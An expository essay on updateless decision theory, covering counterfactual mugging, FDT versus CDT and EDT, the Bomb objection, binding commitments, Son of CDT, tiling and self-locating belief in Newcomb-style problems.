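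Updateless and updating agents can choose differently when payoffs depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a sponsor who is good at predicting what merchants will do pays 0.30 today to anyone who would buy the ship contract for 0.90 after fair weather. The contract is worth only 0.70 then, so the purchase loses 0.20 on average, or 0.10 when weighted by the probability of fair weather. An updateless merchant makes the purchase and gains 0.20 on average overall. An updating merchant refuses to overpay, so it never gets the 0.30. Anyone who inferred the updateless merchant's credence from its prices would conclude that it was far too confident about the ship.

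### Can policy selection always imitate updating?

Soares and Fallenstein's argument that a policy selector can imitate an updating agent, but not the reverse, needs testing. In one of their examples, a researcher can predict an AI system's behavior from its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, but will release it only if quite sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves at least $50 million, so an updating system pays, and the researcher foresees this. A system whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus.

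The choices an updating agent would make after each possible observation together form a policy, so the policy selector has that policy among its options. The selector picks the option with the highest value, so its choice can't have a lower value than the updating agent's policy. This conclusion holds only under certain conditions.

*Rewards must depend on what the agent would do, not on how it decides.* A policy selector can copy an updating agent's actions, but it still gets nothing from a predictor that rewards only agents that update. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory*, exclude such problems as unfair, giving the example of a predictor that rewards only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which tells agents to pick the action that comes first in the alphabet. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the argument covers fewer problems.

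*The agent must estimate the results of its policies correctly.* If the agent has the wrong model of what depends on its policy, the policy it ranks highest may do worse than updating. For example, an agent that wrongly believes every request for money comes from an Omega will pay many ordinary beggars $100 for nothing. An updating agent with the same belief would keep its money. The payments are still worthwhile by the agent's own prior, so the argument holds for expected value under that prior but does not correctly predict the agent's actual wealth.

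*Doing better than an updating agent may not be enough.* Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors and writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this and write 1. It does, and gets $1. The simulation shows that the human will write 9 whatever the agent's policy is, so 1 is the agent's best reply. An updating agent that saw the 9 would also write 1, so the game isn't a counterexample to the argument. But it shows that being able to predict others can weaken an agent's bargaining position, and that choosing policies doesn't by itself prevent this.

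### Which counterfactuals to use

To evaluate a policy, an agent has to work out what would happen if it followed that policy, even if it won't. EDT, CDT and FDT do this differently, and the choice between them is separate from the question of whether to update.

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with *mechanised causal graphs*. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, such as the prediction, the decision and the payoff, with arrows showing what affects what. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, representing the rule that generates it. For a decision, this is the *decision rule*, which amounts to a policy when there is only one decision. A prediction can then depend on the agent's decision rule, which exists when the predictor makes the prediction, rather than on an action the agent has yet to take.

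An agent can evaluate its options as EDT, CDT or FDT does. With each method, the agent can either update on its observations and choose an action, or ignore them and choose a decision rule. This makes six theories. The table shows what each recommends in three problems. In the last one, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
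|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Updating FDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| FDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

With the transparent boxes, the choice depends only on updating, since every agent that updates takes both boxes and every updateless agent takes one. In the twin dilemma, the players observe nothing before choosing, so the choice depends only on how they evaluate counterfactuals. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the twin cooperates with probability p, a CDT agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. An FDT agent treats the twin's choice as another output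 of the same algorithm, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

An updateless CDT agent therefore does worse against its twin than an ordinary EDT agent does. This is another limit on the claim that policy selectors outperform updating agents. The claim holds when both agents use the same counterfactuals.

MacDermott and colleagues also show that switching from actions to policies isn't enough. An agent that sees a full box, updates on it, and then picks a policy will choose one that takes both boxes, because the box is full under every policy it considers. To act as it would have committed to act beforehand, it must also stop conditioning on what it has seen.

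Some problems depend on both questions. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless CDT agent refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays a blackmailer who predicts its behavior from a copy of its *original* source code. The agent's present policy has no physical effect on that copy, so it calculates no benefit from refusing. Counterfactual mugging raises the same issue if Omega scans the agent before the agent chooses a policy.

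### Problems with logical counterfactuals

FDT needs a way to determine what would be true if an algorithm returned an output it does not actually return. For a deterministic algorithm, this means supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and accept that they have no general method for it. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Their formula takes as given a graph of what depends on each algorithm's output. They say that how to construct such graphs from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

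In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. He imagines two calculators that give the same answers, except that one shows a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. They run the same algorithm if the minus sign means "positive" on the second calculator, but different algorithms if it means "negative" on both, and MacAskill argues that no further fact settles which is the case. He also objects that FDT makes rational choice depend on small physical differences. If a brain feature directly causes both a person's choice and the contents of the box, FDT recommends taking both boxes, but if someone examines the same feature and fills the box accordingly, it recommends taking one.

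These are serious objections to FDT, but they don't apply to its updateless part. Counterfactual mugging specifies how Omega's payment depends on the agent's policy, so an agent can calculate the $4,950 without any theory of impossible suppositions. Demski similarly says, in a comment on MacAskill's note, that UDT has a clear meaning in any single-player game with a known structure.

Some researchers hope to do without logical counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined. Their example is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that are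 uncertain about their own policy and treat their choices as evidence about similar agents. This captures some of FDT's intuitions about twins, but these agents evaluate an action by its future consequences, which alone gives them no reason to pay Omega after tails.

### The Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection applies to updatelessness itself. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note with its prediction that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. Under FDT, the agent should take Left.

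The ex ante calculation explains why. Let D be the dollar value of avoiding this death, and let ε be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴. Suppose the predictor simulates an agent who sees the bomb. An agent that would take Left burns only if the predictor errs, so its policy costs εD on average. An agent that would take Right pays $100 unless the predictor errs, so its policy costs 100(1 − ε) on average. Taking Left is the better policy unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. If D is a more ordinary $10 million, taking Left costs a tiny fraction of a cent on average, and it would remain the better policy at any error rate below about one in 100,000.

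Defenders reply that it is unfair to judge a policy only by the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails. A gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost didn't choose badly. The comparison helps, but the case is disturbing because the agent in front of the bomb can still save its life for $100, whereas the gambler's bet is over. A defender has to say that the agent should not save itself, because agents willing to do so then would nearly always have had to pay. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a forum post from August 2025, defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. That explains why the policy does well on average, but not why the average should decide the choice in front of the bomb.

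A commenter on MacAskill's note found an ambiguity that matters more. The story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left for free, and the real agent sees a bomb only because the predictor made a mistake. The expected costs are then quite different:

| Response to seeing the bomb | The simulation sees a bomb | The simulation sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
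| Take Left | εD | εD |
| Take Right | 100(1 − ε) | 100ε |

In the last column, an updateless agent takes Right, because its response to a bomb has no effect on the prediction. The objection therefore works only if the simulation also sees a bomb. In that case, the agent can't be sure it isn't the simulation. A purely selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, it will soon vanish whatever it does, and if it is real, Left will kill it, so it should take Right. UDT can't easily represent this reasoning, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and gives no special weight to whichever copy the agent happens to be. This is a problem if UDT is meant to guide selfish people, but it matters less for a designer who can choose what an artificial agent values.

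A realistic prior would also allow for the agent being misinformed. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that whoever set up the boxes cannot predict anything and always plants a bomb. If D is $10 million, a policy of taking Left then costs about $1,000 on average, ten times as much as taking Right. An updateless agent with this prior would take Right and pay the $100. The intuition for taking Right may come partly from such doubts, which readers are supposed to set aside. But for someone who can set them aside and still finds taking Left absurd, the Bomb is a counterexample to choosing policies by the prior.

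### Too many policies

The procedure is easy to state but usually impossible to carry out, because there are too many policies to compare. With k actions and n possible observations, there are kⁿ policies. An agent that reads the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and then chooses between two actions has 1,048,576 possible observations, so the number of its policies has more than 315,000 digits. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that realistic versions of the FDT, CDT and EDT calculations are all intractable, but say they study the ideal case because they expect limited agents to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

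Without policy dependence, the agent doesn't need to list the policies. It can wait for the observation and update, as the doctor did. An updateless agent with limited time could do this by default and compare policies only when someone might be predicting it. It would sometimes fail to notice a predictor, and would then lose money as an updating agent does. UDT 1.0 also avoids the long list of policies, but it may fail to coordinate with copies of itself.

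Evaluating even one policy can be hard. The function M in McAllister's formula is what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", which estimates what would happen if the agent adopted a given policy. As McAllister notes, Dai did not explain precisely how it works. The agent has to be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't finished, including the one that will determine its own action, but ordinary probability theory assumes that these results are already known.

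Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt to replace the intuition with formal proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that some policy leads to each. In the blackmail problem, the outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million. The agent finds a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, so it refuses. This method would need an oracle to determine which proofs exist, and it works poorly in environments that involve chance. The method can also go wrong when it evaluates a simpler program. If a program always picks "low", then "the program picks high" is provably false. It can then be proved that picking "high" leads to the best outcome, because a false statement implies anything.

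Researchers have built small agents that compare policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a finite set of candidate policies. At each step, it calculates each candidate's expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible, including environments that respond to the policy itself, and samples an action from the best candidate. The set is manageable because it leaves out most policies, so the agent can do well only if the set includes a good one. Unlike the procedure described here, the agent also updates its beliefs after each observation.

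A reasoner with limited time must also decide how long to think before choosing a policy. Thinking changes its probabilities, so it may choose a different policy after a minute of thought than after a year, and it needs a way to decide which probabilities should count as its prior.

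## Binding in advance: commitments, resolutions and self-modification

Someone can accept the arithmetic behind updateless choice and still reject what it recommends in cases like the Bomb. On a common middle view, an agent that expects to meet Omega has good reason to *bind* itself now, by doing something that fixes its later action, but if it reaches the choice unbound, the rational act is still to keep the $100.

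### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended this view in 2004 using a case that involves no predictor. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, retells the case and criticizes the defence. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

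Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up at −9. She could have had 0 by declining every piece, or almost 1 by stopping after the hundredth.

If Eve could bind herself at the start to take only 100 pieces, standard decision theory would permit it, and she would stay in Eden. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that the theory is not at fault, and that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploitable in some situations. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general claim that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

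Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding options to a problem makes it a different problem, and good advice in the new problem doesn't make up for bad advice in the original. Omniscience would help Eve too, but that wouldn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. He accepts that appealing to binding would excuse the theory if *no* decision rule could save Eve without it, but some rules can.

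This objection is stronger for Eve than for the agent facing Omega. Accepting every piece is a dominated policy, and it is hard to see what Eve gains from it. Refusing Omega is not dominated, and the agent that refuses keeps $100. A defender of updating could therefore admit that standard theory fails in Eve's case but deny that it fails for Omega's agent after the coin lands tails.

The principle also affects the argument about riches. In an example from Arntzenius, an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If an EDT agent is told it will win, it bets on the Red Sox to win $2 rather than $1. If it is told it will lose, it also bets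 on the Red Sox, to lose $1 rather than $2. It therefore loses an average of $7 over the ten games, while a CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7.

An EDT agent that could bind itself beforehand would commit to the Yankees, so the Binding Principle would excuse EDT. The principle would not excuse CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor acted before the agent was born, because no commitment could affect what is in the box. Meacham points out that the principle, if true, would favour EDT in the dispute over who ends up rich.

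### Resolutions, dispositions and cohesive decision theory

"Being able to bind oneself" can mean having an extra option, such as signing a contract, or having the willpower to carry out any plan one makes. Meacham notes that willpower is useless to an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because such an agent can't carry out a plan that the theory later forbids. Anyone who appeals to willpower must therefore also change the account of what is rational when the plan is to be carried out.

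Edward McClennen made such a change in his 1990 theory of *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because it adopted it, even when a fresh comparison would favour something else. Gauthier instead judges the rationality of an act by that of the disposition behind it. If it is rational to become someone who would pay the driver, it is rational to pay. Parfit denied this inference. Andreou also discusses arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. These arguments seem least helpful in counterfactual mugging, since Omega's request makes the agent consider the question again.

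A more cautious resolute agent might keep to a plan only while it is better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This agent would pay the driver, because without the plan it would still be in the desert. It would refuse to pay Omega after tails, because by then the plan can only cost it money.

Meacham's own proposal, *cohesive decision theory*, requires no earlier plan. It tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act if it had been able to. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

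CoEU(S) = Σ_w c₀(w : S) × u₀(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, u₀ gives the agent's initial utilities, and c₀(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. This supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory comes in both versions. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Its present credences are part of the description of that problem, so what it has learned still affects what it does.

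The formula closely resembles the one for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed a year earlier. The four approaches differ mainly in what they require of the agent before it meets Omega:

| Approach | Needed beforehand | Agent knew of the deal before the toss | Agent first hears of it after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory with a commitment device | Install the device | Pays | Refuses |
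| Resolute choice | Adopt a plan | Pays | Refuses, unless an earlier plan covers the case |
| Rational dispositions | Acquire the disposition | Pays | Pays if the disposition covers the case |
| Cohesive decision theory | Nothing | Pays | Pays |

An earlier plan can sometimes bind an agent when cohesive decision theory does not. No number of pieces is best for Eve, because one more is always slightly better, so many strategies count as good enough. Cohesive decision theory permits her to stop at some point but does not require it. If she had resolved to stop after 100 pieces, McClennen's theory would require her to stop there.

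Cohesive decision theory can also be a bad guide for an agent that won't follow it later. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10, an evening at home 0, and a drunken one −50, and she thinks she would drink with probability 0.8. Going is then worth −38. But the best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory, she should go. An external device is safer because it doesn't depend on her cooperating later.

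Several people asked Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to defer to its initial credences instead of its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the question assumes the standard view. He thinks the case for any decision rule is that it gives intuitively correct advice. That is a fair reply, but it allows anyone whose intuitions favour refusing Omega to reject his theory on the same grounds.

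### Treating updatelessness as a theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a forum post by Elias Schmied, tries to satisfy both sides by dividing the subject into decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory, which would study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. Its central idea is the "great commitment", a resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. According to the post, someone who makes this commitment will act as FDT recommends without having to claim that burning to death in the Bomb case is rational.

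In a reply to a reader, Schmied calls commitment theory "basically just a different framing for updatelessness" and treats the choice between EDT and CDT as a separate matter. The framing does remove part of the disagreement, because a philosopher who thinks paying Omega is irrational can still study which commitments are worth making and agree that people who make them will pay.

The post also claims that the great commitment is good by definition. This is less convincing, because a commitment that would have been good to make earlier is not always good to make now. Suppose Omega's coin landed tails on Sunday, the agent heard the result that day, and on Monday it considers making the great commitment. Committing on Saturday to pay would have been good. But on Monday, a commitment that covers this coin costs the agent $100 and brings it nothing, so the agent would do better to make a narrower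 commitment that leaves this coin out.

A general commitment can, within its limits, achieve more than a contract about one deal. Nesov's agent hears of Omega too late to sign a contract, but it could have resolved years earlier to pay any Omega it met. The resolution helps only if the agent would keep it, since Omega rewards only what the agent would do. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a resolution when their life was at stake.

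### What a commitment made today can affect

A commitment is useful to a CDT agent only if it comes before whatever it is supposed to influence. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. After birth, a CDT agent sees no benefit in binding itself to take one box, because the commitment would change neither its DNA nor the prediction and would only lose it $1,000.

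CDT recommends the opposite from a standpoint before the agent's birth. If the agent could have chosen its own genes, it would have chosen ones that lead to taking one box, because those genes would have caused the predictor to fill that box. For CDT, the best ex ante policy therefore depends on how early one judges it. EDT recommends taking one box from either standpoint.

Counterfactual mugging adds a second timing issue, because the agent may also learn how the coin landed. Suppose someone tossed Omega's coin before the agent existed. The table shows what committing to pay is worth at different points, assuming a perfect predictor and an agent that would otherwise refuse.

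| When the agent can commit | Value of committing under CDT | Value of committing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, not knowing the result | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| After the prediction, not knowing the result | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | −$100 | −$100 |

It makes no difference whether the coin landed a century ago or will land tomorrow, provided that the agent doesn't know the result and, for CDT, that Omega has yet to make its prediction. In the middle row, a CDT agent thinks its commitment can't change the prediction, so the only effect it expects from committing is the loss of $100 if the coin landed tails. An EDT agent treats its own commitment as evidence that Omega predicted payment.

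If the agent's designers gave it the result as part of its first beliefs, it is in the bottom row from the start and would never have wanted to commit. Whether cohesive decision theory recommends paying depends on what "initial credences" means. If they are the agent's first credences, the agent should refuse, because those credences already include tails. Meacham finds this reading arbitrary and prefers *ur-priors*, the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence. An ur-prior would not include the result, so the evidential version of the theory could still recommend paying. That recommendation would depend on a commitment the agent could never have made, which takes the theory well beyond the middle view.

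### Son of CDT

An artificial agent can bind itself most thoroughly by changing its own code. *Son of CDT* is researchers' name for the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into, or build as its successor, if it could choose any decision procedure.

Soares and Fallenstein describe how this agent behaves in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Suppose a CDT agent is about to be copied and to play the twin prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, it sees that a rewrite will carry over to both players, so it rewrites itself to cooperate. If it misses this chance, neither copy will rewrite itself afterwards, even if it can, because each sees the other as causally separate and so prefers to defect. The agent's values and decision theory are the same at both times, but after the copying, its choice to rewrite itself no longer affects the other player.

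A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will generally choose a successor that always acts in the way that would have been best given what the agent could cause at *t*. The successor does well against predictors who study it after *t*, but as badly as the original agent against those whose predictions don't depend causally on the rewrite. Arbital's *Son of CDT* uses Newcomb's problem to illustrate the difference. The successor takes one box if Omega examines the successor, but takes both if Omega instead examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any agents that the successor builds also treat *t* as special, however much later they are built.

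Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem shows how this limit could cost a system money. As in their virus blackmail problem, a researcher demands $100 million to prevent a $150 million loss, but here the researcher predicts the system's answer from its *original* source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

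A CDT system reasons that the patch can't affect what the researcher infers from the old code. If the researcher expects refusal, there will be no virus, with or without the patch. If the researcher expects payment, the virus will come, and the patched system will lose $50 million more than the unpatched one. If the system has credence p that the researcher expects payment, it expects the patch to cost 50p million dollars. With p close to 1, it would pay nearly $50 million to avoid the patch. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus. A system that treated the old code as another instance of its own algorithm would install the patch and never face the demand.

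Son of CDT therefore differs from a full updateless agent in two ways. It starts from the beliefs that its parent had at the time of the rewrite, so it never pays when its parent had already seen the coin land tails. It also ignores connections between its choices and any prediction that the rewrite did not cause. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't leave a system to find a good decision theory for itself, because a CDT system that improved itself would keep these limits.

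Schmied argues that the second limit hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough to tell how they would respond to the great commitment. This seems right, but it is less reassuring for software, because an exact copy of the old code may survive the rewrite.

### Would an updating AI make itself updateless?

Some people expect advanced AI systems to become updateless without any help from their designers. They assume that an updating agent can choose its successor, and that the results depend only on the successor's policy. If the successor updates and chooses each action separately, then in problems like counterfactual mugging it may follow a policy that is worse according to the agent's present beliefs. If the successor instead keeps those beliefs as a fixed prior and follows the policy that is best under that prior, it can't do worse according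 to those beliefs. They argue that the agent should therefore build the second kind of successor.

This is the argument for a commitment device that covers all future choices at once, and it requires several assumptions. The agent must expect enough policy dependence to make the rewrite worthwhile, and it must be able to tell what its successor would do. Nobody can be rewarding or punishing the successor for how it reasons, since an agent that expected a reward for using alphabetical decision theory might prefer to adopt that theory. The agent must also trust its present beliefs enough to fix them permanently as its prior. Demski argues that an agent with a broad and partly foolish prior should not trust its beliefs that much, which is a problem about how to choose a prior.

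Even if all of this holds, the resulting agent is updateless only from now on. Showing that updateless choice is a stable end point would also require proving that an updateless agent would choose a successor like itself. Researchers call this *tiling*, because each agent in the series repeats the pattern of the last. Demski has written that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT and that UDT's stability is only a conjecture.

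There is also an argument that the conjecture is false as it stands. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, imagines that Alice and Bob each choose a successor, which can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a simple program that never pays, or an updateless EDT agent that uses her prior and values. She gives Bob a 50% chance of building an updateless agent, and thinks that if they both build one, the two agents will almost certainly make the same choice about whether to pay. But she thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob will build or what his successor will do.

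An updateless successor would pay. By Alice's prior, its paying is evidence that Bob's successor, if updateless, pays too. Alice can foresee this, so she expects an updateless successor of Bob's to pay whatever she builds. The two calculations come out differently:

| | If Alice's successor pays | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice when she chooses the successor | $4 | $5 |
| Value calculated by an updateless successor | $4 | about $0 |

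Alice therefore builds the program that never pays. She has observed nothing, so updating plays no role in her choice. An updateless Alice would compare the same figures and build the same program, so she would not build a successor like herself. She and her successor have the same prior and values, but they disagree because the successor's choice correlates with that of Bob's successor and hers doesn't.

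Finnveden suspects this generalizes, and that an EDT agent would want its successor to cooperate based on the *parent's* correlations. The successor would look for evidence about who could have influenced its parent's choice in this way. Like son of CDT, it would keep referring back to the moment of its creation.

The example assumes that neither side can observe or predict the other's choice. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could see what the other had built, the updateless agent would be a much better choice than the program that never pays. The result also depends on Alice's belief that her choice is no evidence about Bob's. If building an updateless agent raised her credence that Bob would build one by more than ten percentage points, she would build it, because the expected gain would exceed the $1 cost.

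Demski replies that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is under what conditions an agent tiles. One could exclude the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that enforces it. He calls this a big assumption, but says it is the sort he would expect to need. Tiling results already assume that the environment responds only to an agent's policy, not to how the agent arrives at it, and he regards the difference between rewriting oneself now and deciding later as a difference in how the agent arrives at its policy. He would also count it as a success if UDT didn't tile without the assumption but still chose a sensible successor.

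The assumption would defeat the counterexample, but it is doubtful in the cases that matter most for AI. Suppose a programmer decides whether to build a system that will take some action, and a vastly more capable descendant of that system faces the same decision a thousand years later. The programmer's choice probably correlates mostly with the choices of other people, and the descendant's with those of other advanced systems. The assumption is more plausible for a small change to an agent that otherwise stays the same. An updating AI may have good reason to bind itself against predictions it can still influence, but that doesn't mean a series of rewrites would end in a fully updateless agent.

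## Updating in ways that preserve the ex ante policy

An agent that binds itself is guarding against its own later reasoning. Some researchers would instead change how the agent updates, so that it can act on its current beliefs and still follow the policy its prior favours. One proposal changes the agent's beliefs about which copy of itself it is. Another makes the agent carry forward the value of possibilities it has ruled out.

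### The agent as its own prediction

A predictor might work by running an exact simulation of the agent. Someone facing the two boxes in Newcomb's problem then can't tell whether they are the real agent or the simulation. Their answer is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which copy of oneself, or which moment, one is, as opposed to what the world is like. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If they are the real agent, it costs them $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each should expect taking one box to gain

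0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above 1/1001. A simulated agent will never spend any money itself, so the argument assumes that it cares how much the real agent gets.

The same reasoning can lead a CDT agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that after heads, Omega runs a simulation of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and sees whether it pays. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the simulation, whose payment brings in $10,000, or the real agent, whose payment costs $100. Under CDT, the expected value of paying is $4,950, the same as its ex ante value. The agent has updated on everything it heard, but it can no longer infer from hearing "tails" how the coin landed. It also has to accept that Omega may be misleading it,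 although Omega never lies in Nesov's story.

Less accurate predictors raise the question of how an agent should divide its credence. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin first. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. The agent therefore decides once after heads and twice after tails, once as itself and once as the simulation.

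The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between, and ask how confident she is in heads. *Halfers* answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake up either way. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. In the predictor's case, a halfer splits the 1/2 credence in tails evenly between the two decisions that follow tails, and so assigns 1/4 to being the simulation. A thirder assigns 1/3 to each of the three possible decisions.

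With the usual prize, both take one box. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, they would disagree:

| | Credence in being the simulation | Gain from taking one box, $1,000,000 prize | Gain from taking one box, $2,500 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$125 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $167 |
| Ex ante value | | $499,000 | $250 |

The thirder's gains are always two thirds of the ex ante gains, because the agent makes 1.5 decisions on average. The thirder therefore makes the choice that is best ex ante. The halfer gives the simulation too little weight and rejects the better policy when the prize is small.

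*Generalised thirding* extends this rule to any number of copies and situations. If N(s) is the number of times the agent is in situation s, its credence in being in s now should be

P(s) = E[N(s)] / Σ E[N(s′)],

where E means the expected number and the sum covers every situation s′ in which the agent might be deciding.

The right updating rule may depend on the agent's decision theory. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses Dutch books and measures of accuracy to argue that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. The calculations above show why. A follower of CDT considers the effects of one decision at a time, so the number of decisions has to enter through the probabilities. A follower of EDT already treats each choice as evidence about what all the copies choose, so thirding would count the copies twice.

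### What the theorems guarantee

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that generalised thirding works whenever everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. In such problems, every ex ante optimal policy is *ratifiable* under CDT, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it never sees a better action. Cooper and colleagues asked how far this extends to predictors and twins that resemble the agent imperfectly. They describe each with a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's action probabilities to the other party's.

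| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients | The agent can model the other party exactly as running simulations, and every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |
| Continuous | The agent can build ever closer simulation models, with ratifiable policies that approach the optimal ones |
| Differentiable (no jumps or corners) | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, without a simulation model |
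| Discontinuous | No reasonable theory of self-locating belief works for every problem |

For the differentiable case, "generalised generalised thirding" also weights each situation by how strongly the party deciding there responds to small changes in the agent's policy.

The theorems do not imply that every ratifiable policy is optimal. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate or to defect by testifying against the other. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Theodora counts as cooperating, Dorothea gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Otherwise, Dorothea gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

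Dorothea can reproduce this function by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her each time and does what the majority do with probability 5/6. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so under generalised thirding her credence in being the real one is only 1/7. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | |
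| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Worst of all policies |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Best of all policies |

Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is ratifiable exactly when the ex ante value does not slope upward from that policy in the direction of any action. This is true of the best policy, but it can also be true of a policy that is only better than its close neighbours. It can even be true of the worst policy, where the slope can be zero even though every small shift raises the value. If Dorothea expects to cooperate 36% of the time, she finds both actions equally good and has no reason to change. She probably wouldn't stay there for long, because a slight rise in her probability of cooperating would make cooperating look better than defecting. Always defecting is harder to leave. If she expects all the simulations to defect, one of them cooperating cannot change the majority, so she strictly prefers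 to defect.

This trouble does not arise in Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging, because the ex ante value rises steadily with the probability of taking one box or paying. It does arise when the agent responds separately to different observations. In the earlier coin problem, for example, an agent gets the $10 or $20 it asks for only if its answers to heads and tails match. Asking for $10 in both cases is ratifiable, since changing only one answer would forfeit the money. This CDT agent can therefore settle on the same inferior policy as UDT 1.0.

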